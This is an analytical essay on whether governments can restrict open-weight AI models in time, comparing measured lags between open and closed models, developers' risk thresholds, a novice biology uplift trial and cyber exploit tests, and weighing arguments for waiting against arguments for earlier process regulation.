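Suppose, using invented numbers, that a closed model gains a dangerous capability on 1 January and open-weight developers will match it six months later, on 1 July. Government testers need two months to establish what the closed model can do. Officials then take five months to agree on a rule and one month to enforce it. The restriction takes effect on 1 September, two months after open-weight models gain the capability. If officials had agreed on the rule beforehand and needed only two weeks to confirm that it applied, the restriction would take effect in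 mid-April, two and a half months before open-weight models gain the capability.

Five months is not a pessimistic guess, since NTIA's report came out nine months after Biden ordered it and could only offer advice. Testing closed models before their release would save some time, but officials can draft a rule even earlier, before there is anything to test.

When NTIA discussed how to make policy under deep uncertainty, it cited work on "dynamic plans", which set out possible actions, evaluations and timelines for reassessment. Its own recommendations include actions and evaluations but no timeline.

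### How long the lag is

NTIA expected open-weight models to match the leading closed ones "within months or years." Later measurements mostly say months.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. They repeated the comparison on many resampled versions of the data and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of them.

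The average lag was four months, but that standard is lenient because an open-weight model can lose in 95% of the resamples and still count as level. When the researchers required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Epoch also said the true gap may be larger, because closed developers don't always release their best models and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that analyzed 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones.

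A general index is a rough guide to danger, since a model can be good at mathematics and poor at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026) gives the most recent estimate for cyber capabilities. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, scored as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and got a similar result in July 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the previous GLM model matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a long simulated attack, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag in cyber capabilities seems to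 have shortened.

By most of these estimates, a government that needed the eight months in the illustration would act too late. The estimates are also averages or snapshots, and the next model may not follow them. Z.ai wrote in *GLM-5.3* that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected." GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and got all its gains from further training. It more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting software flaws. Since the weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, another group with enough skill and computing power might have made similar gains without waiting for Z.ai. A rule that covered only a developer's new releases would not have stopped that group.

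### The case for waiting

Supporters of the report mostly argued that NTIA had too little evidence to justify a restriction. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said in a statement carried by MeriTalk that there was not yet enough evidence of "novel risks," while the evidence of benefits was much clearer. Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, said that many of the purported justifications for restricting weights lacked concrete evidence. Prem Trivedi of the Open Technology Institute said in a statement published by New America that collecting empirical evidence was the right starting point for policy.

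NTIA had a good case for waiting in 2024. It pointed out that information may not be the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, because a person also needs laboratory equipment and practical skill. Hackers already had free attack tools and might not bother to adapt AI models to their work. NTIA thought the largest near-term increase in cyber risk might come from phishing and similar deception. Such deception does real harm, but preventing it is a weak reason to keep a general-purpose model from everyone.

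Restrictions would also have held back research and competition from the first day. Mozilla said in *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* that rash decisions could do "irreparable damage" to open-source AI. Irreversibility is therefore also an argument against restriction. A restriction is easier to reverse than a release, because a government can lift a restriction but can't recall weights. Still, researchers and investors who had moved abroad or into other work might not come back.

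Some harms are easier to stop after a model is released. Besides controls on dangerous materials, NTIA suggested better email filters against phishing and systems that can withstand attacks. Venzke of the ACLU wanted the government to enforce civil rights law, require testing and auditing, and ban uses whose harms nobody can mitigate. Venzke's examples were facial recognition and discriminatory hiring software. Such enforcement works well when the user is an employer or a police department that regulators can find, but less well when someone runs a modified model in private. That person may still need to buy materials or get past a company's defenses, however.

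Later events have supported another objection to restriction, that it would not bind developers in other countries. An American restriction in July 2024 would have applied to Meta's Llama models but left Chinese developers free to publish theirs. The open-weight models that British and American testers have worried about most in 2026, GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi, are all Chinese. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 came out while the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release two closed models.

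Chinese developers can change their behavior, however. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks while selected security partners tested the model (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*), then published them on 25 August 2026 (noze, *GLM-5.3*). Policy analysts quoted in Shen (2026), *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, thought Beijing might soon change its rules. If an American rule depends on Chinese cooperation, there is reason to start drafting and negotiating early, since an agreement between governments takes longer than a domestic regulation.

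These are strong arguments against a restriction in 2024. But none of the five groups explained in its reaction how the government would act in time if the evidence changed. Garcia praised flexibility, and Venzke wanted investment in monitoring "soon." A flexible and well-staffed government could still take too long to decide what to do.

### Can a demand for evidence cause delay?

Seven months after NTIA's report, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argued that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. The paper used the phrase "kicking the can down the road" twice, about calls for evidence in general rather than about NTIA.

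Casper and colleagues argued that the evidence available to governments is biased, because companies choose what to disclose about their models and researchers neglect harms that are hard to measure. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. They compared some calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation.

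On the other side, Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted regulators to understand AI's marginal risks before departing from existing rules. In an article, Bommasani and 16 co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal" policy. NTIA's position was close to theirs.

The tobacco comparison doesn't fit NTIA well, since the agency asked for more research and staff to find harms. The paper's distinction between substantive and process regulation is more useful. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it, for example by making them register large models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they think it is a reason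 to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces the missing evidence.

Even these critics of delay would not necessarily fault NTIA for declining to recommend a ban on publishing weights in 2024, because such a ban is a substantive restriction. They would have more reason to object to NTIA's caution about process, since it wanted to require audits only where an agency already had the authority to do so. A law requiring developers to register their largest models and share test results before release would have shortened the time needed to detect a capability without stopping anyone from publishing weights.

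According to Casper and colleagues, the United States had adopted one of 15 measures for producing evidence by February 2025: a government AI institute. Two others, registration and reporting computing power, existed only as partial proposals. The researchers expected the burden on developers to be light, partly because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had already committed to similar steps. The burden could be heavier for a university or a small company that publishes model weights.

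### When models reached their developers' thresholds

Developers of closed models issued the first warnings within a year of NTIA's report. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches that threshold if it can significantly help people with only basic technical training. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the "High" level for biological and chemical risk in its safety framework. Both companies called these steps precautions and did not say they had proof of danger. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as the first of its models to reach "High" for cybersecurity.

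GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released four months after GPT-5.3-Codex, did about as well as that model on AISI's short cyber tasks at every level of difficulty. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in the same month as GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI used different tests to classify its model, but AISI's comparison suggests that open-weight developers needed about four months to reach a level that OpenAI thought called for extra safeguards.

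Closed models made another large jump in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI cautioned that the lag it had measured does not predict when open-weight models will match these models. Epoch's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 had not matched them when it came out in August. In Z.ai's own tests, however, GLM-5.3 trailed only two of the closed models it tested on one benchmark of exploiting real software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

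The comparison is harder for biology. Alibaba released its open-weight Qwen3-235B in July 2025, only two months after Claude Opus 4 came out. It scored 145.8 on Epoch AI's general index, slightly above Claude Opus 4's 143.4, though the margins of error overlap. The index doesn't measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon, so this is only a hint that there may have been very little time to respond to biological risks before open models caught up.

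### What the models enable people to do

The best evidence on biology comes from a randomized trial reported in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues). In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to work, without human guidance, on five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off.

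Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any individual task was statistically significant, though the AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The widest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight reduction in success) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

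This is good evidence for those who wanted to wait. A model that had prompted its developer to add special protections gave novices, at most, modest help in the laboratory. Tests of a model's knowledge can greatly overstate what a beginner can do with it.

But the trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, which left them only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The researchers also provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial provides little evidence about skilled users or specialized biology tools, and it can't show what the much stronger models of late 2026 would do for a novice.

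The trial's timing supports the argument that proof would come too late. Nearly eight months passed between the first laboratory session and publication. By then, Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K2.5, which scores higher on Epoch's general index than Claude Opus 4 or the other leading models available when the trial began. If the trial had found a large effect, the evidence would have been published after open-weight models of similar general ability were already available.

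Practical tests of cyberattacks give more cause for concern. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. It succeeded for six releases, for about $1,000 each. A closed model of equal ability could presumably do the same, but its developer could notice the activity and cut off the customer. The marginal risk of the open weights is the loss of that control. Axios also reported in August that the security firm Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Open-source agent software can run on closed models too, so this alone doesn't show that open weights made the attack possible.

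Defenders use open-weight models too. Hugging Face, a site that hosts them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replied that attackers adapt faster, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. The Firefox result suggests that software makers can help defenders by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which protects users whether attackers use open or closed models.
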